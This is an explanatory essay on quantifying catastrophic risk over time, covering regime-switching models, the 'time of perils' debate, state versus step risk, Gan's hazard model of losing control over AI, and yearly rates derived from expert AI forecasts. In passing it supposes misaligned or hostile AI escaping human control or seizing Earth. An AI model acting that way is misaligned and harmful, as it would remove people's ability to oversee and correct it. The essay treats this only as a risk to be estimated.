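In both examples the forecaster knows the starting regime. Starting from a long-run average gives a different correction. Suppose the world has a 3 percent chance each year of leaving the dangerous regime and a 1 percent chance each year of returning to it, so that it would spend a quarter of the time there if no catastrophe intervened. The average risk is then about 0.5 percent a year. At a constant rate, that gives a 39 percent chance of catastrophe over a century, while the regime-switching model gives 32 percent from an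 unknown starting regime. If the regimes never changed, the figure would be 22 percent, because only the quarter of worlds that started in the dangerous regime would be at serious risk. For a given average, longer-lasting regimes therefore lower the chance of at least one catastrophe.

### Fitting the model to a record

Economists use these models for recessions, financial crises and changes of government policy. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, credits Goldfeld and Quandt with bringing Markov switching into econometrics in 1973. Engineers working on speech recognition developed similar models, which they called "hidden Markov models". The version most economists now use comes from Hamilton's 1989 paper, which showed how to infer an unobserved regime step by step from the data.

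Each step starts with the probability of each regime in the previous period. The analyst applies the switching chances, weights each regime by how well it predicts the new observation, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that near misses happen in 5 percent of calm years and 30 percent of dangerous ones, and that before this year's data arrive the chance of being in the dangerous regime is 10 percent. A near miss raises it to

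(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 40 percent,

while a year without one lowers it to 8 percent. With the switching rates of the last example, a second near miss the year after the first would raise it to 80 percent.

The same steps also give the probability of each observation given the earlier ones. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record, and a computer can search for the hazards and switching chances that maximise it. The Bayesian alternative is to draw hazards and switching chances given a guess at the past regimes, then draw the regimes given those values, and repeat.

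The main difficulty is that records contain few switches. Hamilton notes that most applications therefore use only two or three regimes and hold the switching probabilities constant. Even testing for a second regime is difficult, because if there is only one, the switching probabilities have no true values to estimate and the usual likelihood-ratio test gives misleading results.

A single observed switch barely constrains the projection. If a record contains 50 years in a dangerous regime and one exit from it, the best estimate of the exit rate is 2 percent a year, but a 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 11 percent. With an annual risk of 2 percent, as in the first example, the lower limit gives a century risk of 85 percent and the upper limit gives 16 percent.

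Hamilton also advises against assuming that a change is permanent. A government can reverse a change of policy, so a model should usually allow for a return to the earlier regime. A treaty can also collapse, although the invention of a weapon is permanent.

### A regime missing from the record

A change of regime is hardest to allow for when the new regime has not happened yet. If every year on record belongs to a calm regime, no fitting method can estimate the hazard of the dangerous one, and a model fitted to that record will project the calm regime's hazard indefinitely.

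Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, offer a partial solution. Their model divides a record into regimes separated by breaks, each regime with its own parameters, and treats those parameters as draws from a wider "meta distribution". The more alike past regimes were, the narrower the meta distribution and the more likely the next regime is to resemble them. A forecast averages over the possibilities of no break, one break or several breaks before the target date, drawing each new regime's parameters from the meta distribution, and gives new regimes more weight as the horizon lengthens.

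Hamilton's model is a special case in which regimes come from a short list and can recur. Assuming recurrence makes the estimates more precise if regimes do recur, but if they don't, the estimates may never approach the right values, even with unlimited data.

Pesaran and colleagues tested the method on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997 and forecast the next 60 months from the end of 1997. The method's typical error (root mean square) was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole record without breaks and 2.00 for one fitted to the latest five years. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate fell in the outer tails of the forecasts about two-thirds of the time when they assumed no new break, and never when they allowed for breaks. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one series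 over five years in which interest rates fell sharply, which favours any method that expects breaks.

A similar calculation for catastrophes shows how much the century risk depends on the meta distribution. Suppose the present annual risk is 0.1 percent, and the regime has a 1 percent chance of ending each year. The next regime lasts for the rest of the century, and its annual risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. The century risk is then 28 percent, about three times the constant-rate figure, and more than half of it comes from the 10 percent case. Using the average of the four rates, 2.8 percent, for the new regime would give 51 percent, which is far too high because it ignores uncertainty about the new rate.

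Interest rates went through seven regimes in fifty years, so Pesaran and colleagues could estimate how widely regimes vary. There is no such record for human extinction, so the forecaster has to choose the meta distribution, and above all its upper end, by judgement.

The economist Matt Clancy avoids this choice in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) by assuming a constant annual chance that the world leaves its present "epistemic regime", in which past trends are a useful guide. The change could be nuclear war, explosive economic growth or the loss of control over AI. In the baseline model, Clancy assumes that a policy affects neither this chance nor what happens afterwards, so outcomes after the change cancel out when he compares policies. The annual chance of a change then works like a discount rate. The method can compare two science budgets, but it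 cannot estimate total risk because it leaves out the period after the change, when much of the danger may lie. Clancy drops the assumption that policy has no such effects when the policy itself could affect the risk of extinction.

Expert forecasts can also suggest a regime that is absent from the historical record. Clancy takes forecasts from a 170-person tournament on existential risk and derives yearly chances of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of humanity. The specialists' forecasts imply an annual chance of 0.18 percent up to 2030, 0.35 percent from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05 percent from 2050 to 2100. Extending the first rate from 2023 to 2100 would give a total risk of 13 percent, and extending the second would give 24 percent, but the specialists forecast 10 percent by 2100. The generalist forecasters expected a much smaller rise, from 0.04 to 0.06 percent, and then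 a slight fall. Clancy calls this weak evidence, because most of the changes are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters and only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity.

### The "time of perils"

The astronomer Carl Sagan used the term "time of perils" for a rise in risk followed by a lasting fall. Risk rises when new technology gives a civilisation the power to destroy itself, and falls if the civilisation learns to control that power. Shulman's argument against a constant hazard, discussed earlier, relied on giving such a future some probability. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad asks how much depends on this possibility and whether it is likely.

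Thorstad starts with a simple model, developed by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 - r) / r.

The future is worth four centuries like the present one if the risk is 20 percent a century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent. If r is the risk per century and v is the value of one century, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. A world that survives the century gets v/r on average, so the cut is worth f × v at any level of risk. A 10 percent cut is therefore worth a tenth of a century. High risk makes the cut larger in percentage points, but it also shortens the future that the cut protects.

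Permanent improvements do little to change this if risk stays high. When the starting risk is 20 percent, cutting the risk in every future century by 10 percent is worth only 0.56 of a century, and even a 90 percent cut is worth 45 centuries. Thorstad concludes that people who think current risk is high can assign great expected value to the future only if they also think the risk will later fall a long way and stay low.

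Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century for N centuries and much lower afterwards. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160.0 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The value is high only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. In the text, Thorstad gives a value of 160 for a later risk of 0.1 percent, but the formula gives 16.

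The steep decline from left to right depends partly on treating N as known. If the dangerous period lasts exactly 20 centuries, with a 20 percent risk in each, the chance of surviving it is 1.2 percent. If it instead has a 5 percent chance of ending after each century, it still lasts 20 centuries on average without a catastrophe, but the chance of reaching safety is 17 percent. With a later risk of 0.1 percent, the value of the cut rises from 0.4 to about 4 centuries. Uncertainty about the length therefore weakens Thorstad's first condition considerably, but it doesn't affect the second, because the later risk still limits how long a safe world can be expected to last.

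### Will the risk fall?

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall. People who think current risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. On its own, this suggests that the risk will rise. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect it to fall.

One way risk could fall is for humanity to become wiser. Ord hopes that civilisation as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would reduce risk by the required amount. If a country with 5 percent of the world's population now considers only its own citizens, it would give human survival 20 times as much weight after joining a united world, which Thorstad considers far too small an increase. For India or China, the increase would be only about sixfold. Voters might also reject a government much more patient than they are.

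A stronger argument comes from a growth model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, the risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Thorstad calls this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but objects that the main dangers come from technology rather than consumption, and that technology also drives the safety sector. For example, research on deflecting asteroids could help someone steer one towards Earth. The result also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, but each country would rather others paid for safety.

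Clancy gives some evidence that rich societies give safety more priority as they grow. Health has taken a rising share of research spending, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But these trends mostly concern dangers that harm people now, so they don't show that countries will pay to prevent a global catastrophe that would mostly harm foreigners and future generations.

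The last argument is that settlements on other planets would survive a disaster on Earth. Thorstad accepts this for natural disasters, but Ord puts the risk from them at only one in 10,000 this century, out of a total of one in six. A hostile AI that controlled Earth, or a group able to release a pathogen everywhere on it, could probably reach Mars too. Distant star systems would offer better protection, but settling them would take many millennia, far too long to keep a dangerous period short.

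Thorstad's working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), called the hypothesis "probably false", while the later version calls the arguments for it inconclusive. The claim that risk will stay high needs support, as does the claim that it will later fall. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and at a risk of 20 percent a century its chance of lasting that long would have been about one in 10²⁹¹. Anyone who accepts a 20 percent risk today therefore already believes in one recent change of regime, in which risk rose. That makes a second change easier to imagine, but it provides no evidence that risk will fall next time.

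### The replies

In a footnote, *High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that AI might end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage the other risks. This is a large omission. According to Bernard (2023), in the Rethink Priorities report *Charting the precipice*, Ord attributed about 10 percentage points of this century's risk to misaligned AI, more than half of the total. Misaligned AI is also the danger that many proponents expect to pass.

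The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* centres its reply on this possibility. It treats the arrival of superintelligent AI as a step risk, a transition that humanity would not have to survive again every century. Superintelligence might also be impossible, and a benign system might permanently suppress the remaining risks. The post gives a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Asked why 5 percent rather than 0.5 or 50, its author called the figure a subjective judgement but felt confident that 0.5 percent was too low.

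That credence is enough to refute a constant 20 percent risk as a description of the distant future. The value of reducing risk today also depends on how low the risk falls after the dangerous period. With a 5 percent credence in a two-century dangerous period followed by a risk of 0.01 percent a century, Thorstad's 10 percent cut is worth about eight centuries. If the later risk is one in a million a century, the cut is worth about 800 centuries.

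In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis makes reducing risk astronomically valuable on many assumptions. With that chance, if later centuries are worth no more than this one, the 10 percent cut in risk is worth a thousand centuries only when the later risk is below about one in 60 billion per century. If the value of each century instead grows with the square of its distance from today, a later risk of about 0.03 percent per century is low enough. Thorstad's broader answer was that no single argument has to defeat longtermism, the view that the best actions today are those that most benefit the far future, because several arguments could each remove a few zeroes from the estimate.

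Bernard examines the AI-based version and breaks it into 18 premises, from "it will be much harder to build aligned than misaligned AI" to claims about the moral value of a large future. He gives no probability for any of them but considers a low credence in the full argument reasonable, possibly below 1 percent. If the premises were independent, the argument would have a probability of 0.6 percent with each premise at 75 percent, and 15 percent with each at 90 percent. But they are probably not independent, and Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the argument may hold without all of them. An estimate of the chance of survival can also leave out the later premises, which concern whether a long future would be good, and include routes to safety that don't involve AI. The credence in a lasting fall in risk should therefore be higher than the credence in the full argument.

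The dispute affects projections over a century much less than projections over many millennia. The table again uses the dangerous regime, which has a 2 percent annual risk and a 3 percent chance of ending each year.

| Annual risk after the dangerous regime | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 13% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 55% | 0.003% |
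| 0.01% | 59% | 22% |
| 0.001% | 60% | 54% |
| 0.001%, with a 1% annual chance of danger returning | 48% | practically zero |

Over a century, the chance of survival depends heavily on whether the dangerous regime can end, but a hundredfold difference in the risk afterward changes that chance by only five percentage points. Over 10,000 years, the same difference determines whether survival is likely or almost impossible. The chance of relapsing into the dangerous regime matters as much. Lowering it from 1 percent to 0.01 percent a year raises the chance of surviving 10,000 years from practically zero to about 36 percent.

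## Projecting AI risk that grows with capability

Regime models assign a fixed annual risk to each period, however fast technology advances within it. A fixed rate suits a danger such as an accidental missile launch, which could happen on any day the missiles are on alert, but it suits AI less well because part of the danger comes from building stronger models. A year in which companies train three new generations of AI may be much more dangerous than a year in which they train none.

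### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risk from step risk. State risk accrues with the time spent in a situation. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk accrues with each advance, and its total generally doesn't depend on how long the advance takes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Ord calls this transition risk. Most natural risks are state risks, and the forum's entry considers AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. AI also carries state risk, since a model can do harm at any time while it is in use.

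Suppose each of the next three generations of AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, no further generations follow, and other dangers add a steady hazard of 0.5 percent a year. Over 30 years the cumulative hazard is

H = 3 × 0.0513 + 30 × 0.005 = 0.304,

which gives a 26 percent risk. The answer is the same whether the three generations arrive within three years or over all thirty. The annual rate is very different, however. If they all arrive in the first three years, the hazard in those years averages 5.6 percent a year, and projecting it over 30 years gives a risk of 82 percent. If they arrive evenly over 30 years, the average is 1 percent a year.

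Forecasters should therefore estimate step risk per generation of AI or per unit of capability, not per calendar year, and convert it to years only at the end, using a separate forecast of how fast AI will advance. A slower path to the same technology has the same step risk, because it includes the same advances, but more state risk, because state risk accumulates over time. A path avoids step risk only by leaving out some of the advances.

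### Gan's hazard model

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan combines both kinds of risk in one equation. Gan built the model to study limits on monthly risk and on delay, but it also shows how risk could build up along a path of rapid progress. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The path starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The monthly hazard is

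hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × exp(-S).

F is the capability of the most advanced model, on a scale from 0 at the start of the path to 1 at the end, and speed is the gain in F per month. The state hazard h(F) is the danger per month of operating a model with capability F. The step hazard k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by speed gives a danger per month. Both hazards assume no safety knowledge.

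S is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for aligning, understanding and testing AI models. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard, since exp(-0.69) is about one half. In the basic model, knowledge gained from a weak AI protects equally well against every stronger one.

At the start, when S is zero, Gan's functions give

[0.00235 + 0.190 × 0.0123] × 1 = 0.0047 a month.

At the end of an 18-month path they give

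[2.82 + 8.07 × 0.349] × exp(-1.55) = 1.20 a month.

A hazard rate can exceed 1 because it is a rate at one moment rather than a probability. If it stayed at 1.20 per month for a whole month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 70 percent.

Research speed rises 28-fold between these two moments. Total computing power doubles every six months, so it is eight times as large by the end. Research speed grows with the square root of the computing power used for research, which accounts for a factor of 2.8. The remaining factor of ten comes from better AI models, which do research ten times as fast at the end of the path as at the start with the same computing power. Each unit of capability also becomes nine times as dangerous, even after allowing for safety knowledge. Together these changes make the monthly hazard about 255 times as high.

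Safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month when the lab uses its usual 5 percent of computing power for safety research. Each month of research therefore reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent. A larger share speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Moving all computing power into safety would therefore make learning only 2.7 times as fast.

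### Where the numbers come from

All of these values are assumed or fitted rather than measured. The 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over that period come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the overall level of hazard to match the 75 percent. In the same example, the risk falls to about 40 percent if outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan models that regime as an initial 12-month pause in the growth of computing power, and solves for the rate of safety learning that would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent.

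The rest are Gan's own assumptions. State and step risk each make up half of the hazard at every date, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the upper half of the capability scale. Gan's companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) lists which inputs are assumed, which are fitted and which come from the AI Futures Project. Another, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), describes the results as a conditional scenario built from risk judgments and repeats the main comparison with a total risk of 25 percent.

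The scenario therefore shows how a given total risk could accumulate if progress accelerates and stronger AI is more dangerous, but it provides no evidence that the risk is 75 percent.

### The path over 18 months

The table shows the scenario at full speed, with the lab keeping its usual division of computing power and no regulation slowing it. For a world that has avoided catastrophe so far, the last two columns compare the scenario's risk over the remaining months with the risk if the hazard stayed at its current level.

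| Month | Capability F | Monthly hazard | Risk so far | Remaining risk | Remaining risk at the current rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0047 | 0% | 75% | 8% |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 4% | 74% | 12% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.035 | 15% | 71% | 19% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.103 | 29% | 65% | 27% |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.366 | 52% | 48% | 31% |
| 18 | 1 | 1.20 | 75% | – | – |

Projecting the starting monthly rate over 18 months gives a cumulative hazard of 0.0047 × 18 = 0.085, or a risk of 8 percent, while the actual risk in the scenario is 75 percent. Updating the rate as time passes helps little. With one month to go, projecting the current rate gives a risk of 31 percent for that month, but the correct figure is 48 percent. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months, and nearly half in the last month alone.

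Assuming that the hazard grows at a constant rate also underestimates the risk, because the growth speeds up. The monthly hazard roughly doubles in the first six months, and a forecaster who fits an exponential to that rise and extends it to month 18 gets a risk of only 29 percent.

The opposite mistake is to start from the total risk and spread it evenly over the period. At a constant rate, a 75 percent risk over 18 months is 7.4 percent a month, which implies a 60 percent risk in the first year, four times the scenario's 15 percent.

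A year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence of safety here. Suppose a forecaster thinks Gan's scenario and a harmless one are equally likely. After 12 months without a catastrophe, the forecaster's credence in Gan's scenario falls only from 50 to 46 percent. It would fall to 28 percent if the same total risk were spread evenly over the 18 months. An exchangeable model would therefore lower the risk estimate far too quickly during the early, safer part of such a path.

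The constant-rate projection is still too low under quite different inputs. With a total risk of 25 percent and the same shape, projecting the starting rate gives 1.7 percent. With a total of 75 percent and a path of 36 months, it gives 4 percent. Even if every unit of capability were equally dangerous, the acceleration of research alone would cause a large error, with a projection of 27 percent instead of 75. The size of the error depends on Gan's assumptions, but the projection is too low whenever the hazard rises along the way.

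### The argument for faster growth

If the dangerous part of the path is unavoidable, getting through it sooner could reduce the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, develop this argument for technology in general. Their simplest model has only state risk. The hazard rate h(A) depends on the level of technology A, and the cumulative hazard is the sum over all levels of

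hazard rate at that level × time spent there.

If the world moves through a range of technology twice as fast, it spends half as long there and so accumulates half the hazard. The hazard rate may rise faster in the short run, but its peak is no higher and ends sooner. Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard rate then stays positive forever, and even a low rate makes a catastrophe certain in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that returning the world to its state in 1924 would mostly force people to relive the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century.

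The argument holds only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe fast enough for the cumulative hazard to be finite, and if the acceleration applies equally to everything that affects the risk, including safety measures. If the cumulative hazard is infinite, catastrophe is certain in the long run, and a temporary acceleration can't change that. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make the hazard rate fall fast enough for the total to become finite.

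Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample for the second condition. The hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is technology and the denominator represents safety measures that improve with calendar time t, regardless of other technology. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If A instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5, dangerous technology arrives before the safety measures are ready, so the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

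To explain why technology might become safe, they extend Aschenbrenner's growth model, described earlier. The danger now comes from technology itself, which answers one of Thorstad's objections. Society chooses what share of its potential consumption to give up for safety. In their simulation, doubling technology doubles the hazard if that share stays the same, while halving consumption at a given level of technology cuts the hazard to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology and spends all of the gain on safety therefore halves its hazard.

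As in the earlier model, people will spend that much only if extra consumption loses its value to them fast enough as they get richer. If it does, the hazard rate rises and later falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Otherwise, the hazard rate never falls fast enough for lasting survival.

In the simulation, the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year, grows by 2 percent of its value each year for about 25 years, and then declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely is 65 percent. If the hazard stayed at 0.1 percent, the chance of survival would fall to 65 percent after about 430 years and keep falling. The starting hazard matches the Stern Review's figure, which was only an assumption, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate the risk.

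In this simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the eventual chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world skips ten years of danger. It also raises the risk over the next decade from 1.1 to 1.3 percent. Faster growth can therefore raise the risk over a fixed horizon while lowering it over the whole future, so a projection for a decade or a century may not show whether it helps long-term survival.

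### When faster progress adds step risk

In Gan's equation, step risk per month is proportional to speed. If speed doubles, step risk per month doubles and the months needed for a given advance halve, so the total step risk doesn't change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for other relationships by making step risk per month proportional to speed raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total by 2^(ζ-1). With ζ = 0.5 the total falls by 29 percent, with ζ = 1 it stays the same, and with ζ = 2 it doubles.

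A value above 1 means that advances are more dangerous together than one at a time. This could happen if a lab trained each new model before it had understood the last one. The total then includes a cost of going too fast as well as a cost of going too slowly. If state risk is a per month and step risk is b × speed², the hazard per unit of capability is

a/speed + b × speed.

This is lowest when speed equals √(a/b), which is above zero whenever there is any state risk.

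In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and could easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, takes the paper to mean that slowing down usually makes civilisational failure more likely. But it also quotes a passage in which faster growth raises step risk when ζ is above 1, and the safest rate may be finite. If state risk exists, that passage rules out zero growth as the safest choice, but it leaves open whether the present rate is too high.

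Safety policy can widen the range of ζ in which acceleration lowers risk. In the 2024 version, once society is giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative step risk as long as ζ is below a threshold that depends on people's preferences and the returns to safety spending. The threshold is 5 with the simulation's values. This result depends partly on safety measures that can cover several experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well however many laboratories are active. Protective equipment, by contrast, must be bought for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that other plausible models might not have this tendency.

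### Slowing down to gain safety knowledge

The case for slowing down is that extra months give researchers time to learn how to make later models safe. The table shows Gan's scenario with and without this benefit. "Half speed" means that the world takes twice as long to pass through every level of capability. The first two rows assume that safety knowledge depends only on the level of capability reached, so extra time adds none. In the third row, safety knowledge grows with time at Gan's fitted rate.

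| Assumption | Half speed | Full speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time adds no safety knowledge | 88% | 75% | 65% |
| The same, with step risk per month rising as speed squared | 82% | 75% | 82% |
| Extra time adds safety knowledge at Gan's rate | 43% | 75% | 87% |

The first row is a simplified version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument, and the third is the argument for slowing down. They differ mainly in what they assume makes the world safe. Going faster brings safety sooner if safety comes from better technology or greater wealth, but it means reaching dangerous models with less protection if safety depends on months of research that faster progress can't replace. At half speed, the two effects cancel when each added month produces about 30 percent as much safety knowledge as Gan assumes for an ordinary month.

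The wealth effect in the simulation works over decades. At 2 percent annual growth, people would be only 3 percent richer after 18 months, which is too little to change how much they spend on safety. Growth might be far faster once AI automates research, but governments would then have to respond within months.

Gan gives a simple test for a short pause after which the lab continues at its original pace. One month of pause changes the cumulative hazard by approximately

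current state hazard - (knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead).

At the start, this is 0.0024 - 0.086 × 1.386, or a fall of 0.117. A pause at that point helps even if a month of research removes only 0.2 percent of later hazard. For a pause to help at month 12, a month of research must remove 1.4 percent. This rises to almost 5 percent at month 15 and about 24 percent at month 17. At the fitted rate of 8.3 percent, pausing stops helping just before month 16, because the existing model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

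A 12-month pause at the start lowers the total risk from 75 to 15 percent if the lab moves its research computing power into safety and then resumes the original path. If half of the safety knowledge became useless as models advanced from the start to the end of the path, the risk would fall only to 31 percent. Later research may also be more productive because researchers can study stronger models. If both effects are included, the best time to start the pause is month 9.

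These results don't show that slowing down works, because Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to the assumption that a year's pause would cut the risk to 40 percent. One rule stretches the path to 30 months by limiting capability research. It raises the risk by 5 percentage points if safety research produces nothing, but lowers it by 59 points at the fitted productivity. The rule also raises the share of computing power for safety from 5 to 25 percent, so the extra time accounts for only part of that fall.

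A pause can lower the risk even without any learning, for a reason closer to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. If computing power keeps growing while the lab waits, the lab later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. With this growth, a 12-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario lowers the risk by almost 5 points, but a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises it. If step risk rises more than proportionally with speed (ζ above 1), the faster progress after the pause could cancel the benefit.

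In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two of the rules that reduce the leading country's own risk raise global risk when a second country starts six months behind and keeps racing. These rules slow the leader late in its development of AI, so the rival can catch up when AI is already very capable.

*Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, reports that he opposed rapid progress in computer hardware because he judged the state risk of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI. If that judgement is right, waiting before the dangerous path begins adds little risk. A comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly objects that speeding up may not be the safest choice if risk is low today and the peak from AI is very high. If all the risk were state risk, a higher peak would make speed more valuable, since the world has to cross the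 peak anyway. But the objection works if the time before the peak can be used to lower it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, often favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He judges timing by what is best for people alive today, many of whom would die of other causes during a long delay, rather than by which path has the lowest existential risk. His analysis therefore can't settle the dispute about cumulative risk.

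### If the danger continues after the transition

Gan's total of 75 percent includes only the risk up to the point when F reaches 1, on the assumption that the danger then ends, for example because AI still under human control helps to align its successors. A projection over a decade or a century has to include any risk that remains after that.

At full speed, the state hazard of the final model is 0.60 a month, half of the total of 1.20. If the model stays in use and safety research continues at the same pace, this hazard falls by 8.3 percent a month. The cumulative hazard after the transition is then

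0.60 / 0.086 = 6.9,

five times the 1.39 accumulated during the transition itself. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether drops from 25 percent to about one in 4,000. To keep the total risk below 80 percent, the remaining hazard would have to halve about every eight days. The 75 percent figure therefore relies on a very abrupt end to the danger.

Gan avoids this result by keeping the total risk at 75 percent and spreading it over a longer period. If the full state hazard of the final model continues in this way, the risk during the 18 months is 21 percent, and most of the risk comes later. A forecaster who adds a risk for later years to a published AI risk estimate may therefore count the same danger twice, unless the source gives an end date for its estimate.

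Delays late in the transition are also more valuable if the state hazard continues afterwards, because knowledge gained just before the transition ends reduces risk throughout the later period. One rule in Gan's comparison requires labs to do research with older models, which slows progress mostly in the final months. The rule lowers total risk by 7 points if danger ends with the transition and by 30 points if the state hazard continues.

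Even a small permanent hazard adds up over a century. If the world has a 25 percent chance of getting through Gan's transition and then faces a 0.01 percent risk each month for 100 years, the total risk is 78 percent. At 0.1 percent a month, it is 92 percent. Capability may also keep rising beyond the end of Gan's scale, and each further advance could add step risk. A long projection therefore needs estimates of how many such advances remain and how dangerous the world is between them.

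## Deriving yearly rates from AI forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

Most forecasters estimate the chance that an AI catastrophe will have happened by some date, such as 2050 or 2100, rather than the risk per generation of models or per unit of capability. If they do this for two or more dates, simple arithmetic gives the average hazard rate between each date and the next.

### From cumulative probabilities to yearly rates

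If P(t) is the forecast probability that the event happens by date t, the survival probability is S(t) = 1 - P(t). The hazard that accumulates between dates t₁ and t₂ is the logarithm of the ratio of the two survival probabilities. Dividing by the number of years gives the average hazard rate:

h = ln(S(t₁) / S(t₂)) / (t₂ - t₁).

S is 1 on the day of the forecast, so the first period's yearly rate depends on only one forecast figure. Each yearly rate is an average over its period, and the risk may be concentrated in any part of that period.

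The best recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the institute's 2025 announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. It also has 60 superforecasters, people who did unusually well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

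The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. For each of two scenarios, panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

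Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the risk at 1 percent by 2030 and 5 percent by 2050. The survival probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, so the cumulative hazard between those dates is ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.041, or 0.21 percent a year over 20 years. The table gives the yearly rate for each period, taking "by 2030" to mean the end of that year, about four and a half years after the survey.

| Period | Rapid: risk by end of period | Rapid: yearly rate | Slow: risk by end of period | Slow: yearly rate |
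|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 1% | 0.22% | 0.08% | 0.018% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 5% | 0.21% | 1% | 0.046% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 10% | 0.11% | 2% | 0.020% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold. That matches the yearly rates after 2030, but before then the rate in the rapid scenario is about 13 times the rate in the slow one.

Hazard rates from independent causes add up, so we can use them to separate AI risk from other risks. The median expert gave a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid. This is a cumulative hazard of 0.163, of which AI's 10 percent risk accounts for 0.105, or 65 percent. The remaining 0.057 corresponds to a 5.6 percent risk from everything else. The 65 percent share agrees well with the median expert's direct estimate that AI accounts for about two-thirds of the total risk in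 that scenario.

### Extending the first rate to 2100

The table compares the panel's forecasts for 2050 and 2100 with projections that use only its 2030 forecasts and assume the same yearly rates continue.

| | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress, panel's forecast | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid progress, first rate extended | 5.3% | 15.3% |
| Slow progress, panel's forecast | 1% | 2% |
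| Slow progress, first rate extended | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Extending a constant rate can err in either direction, even for the same experts answering the same question. It overshoots by half in the rapid scenario, because the panel's implied rate halves after 2050, and undershoots by a third in the slow scenario, because the rate more than doubles after 2030.

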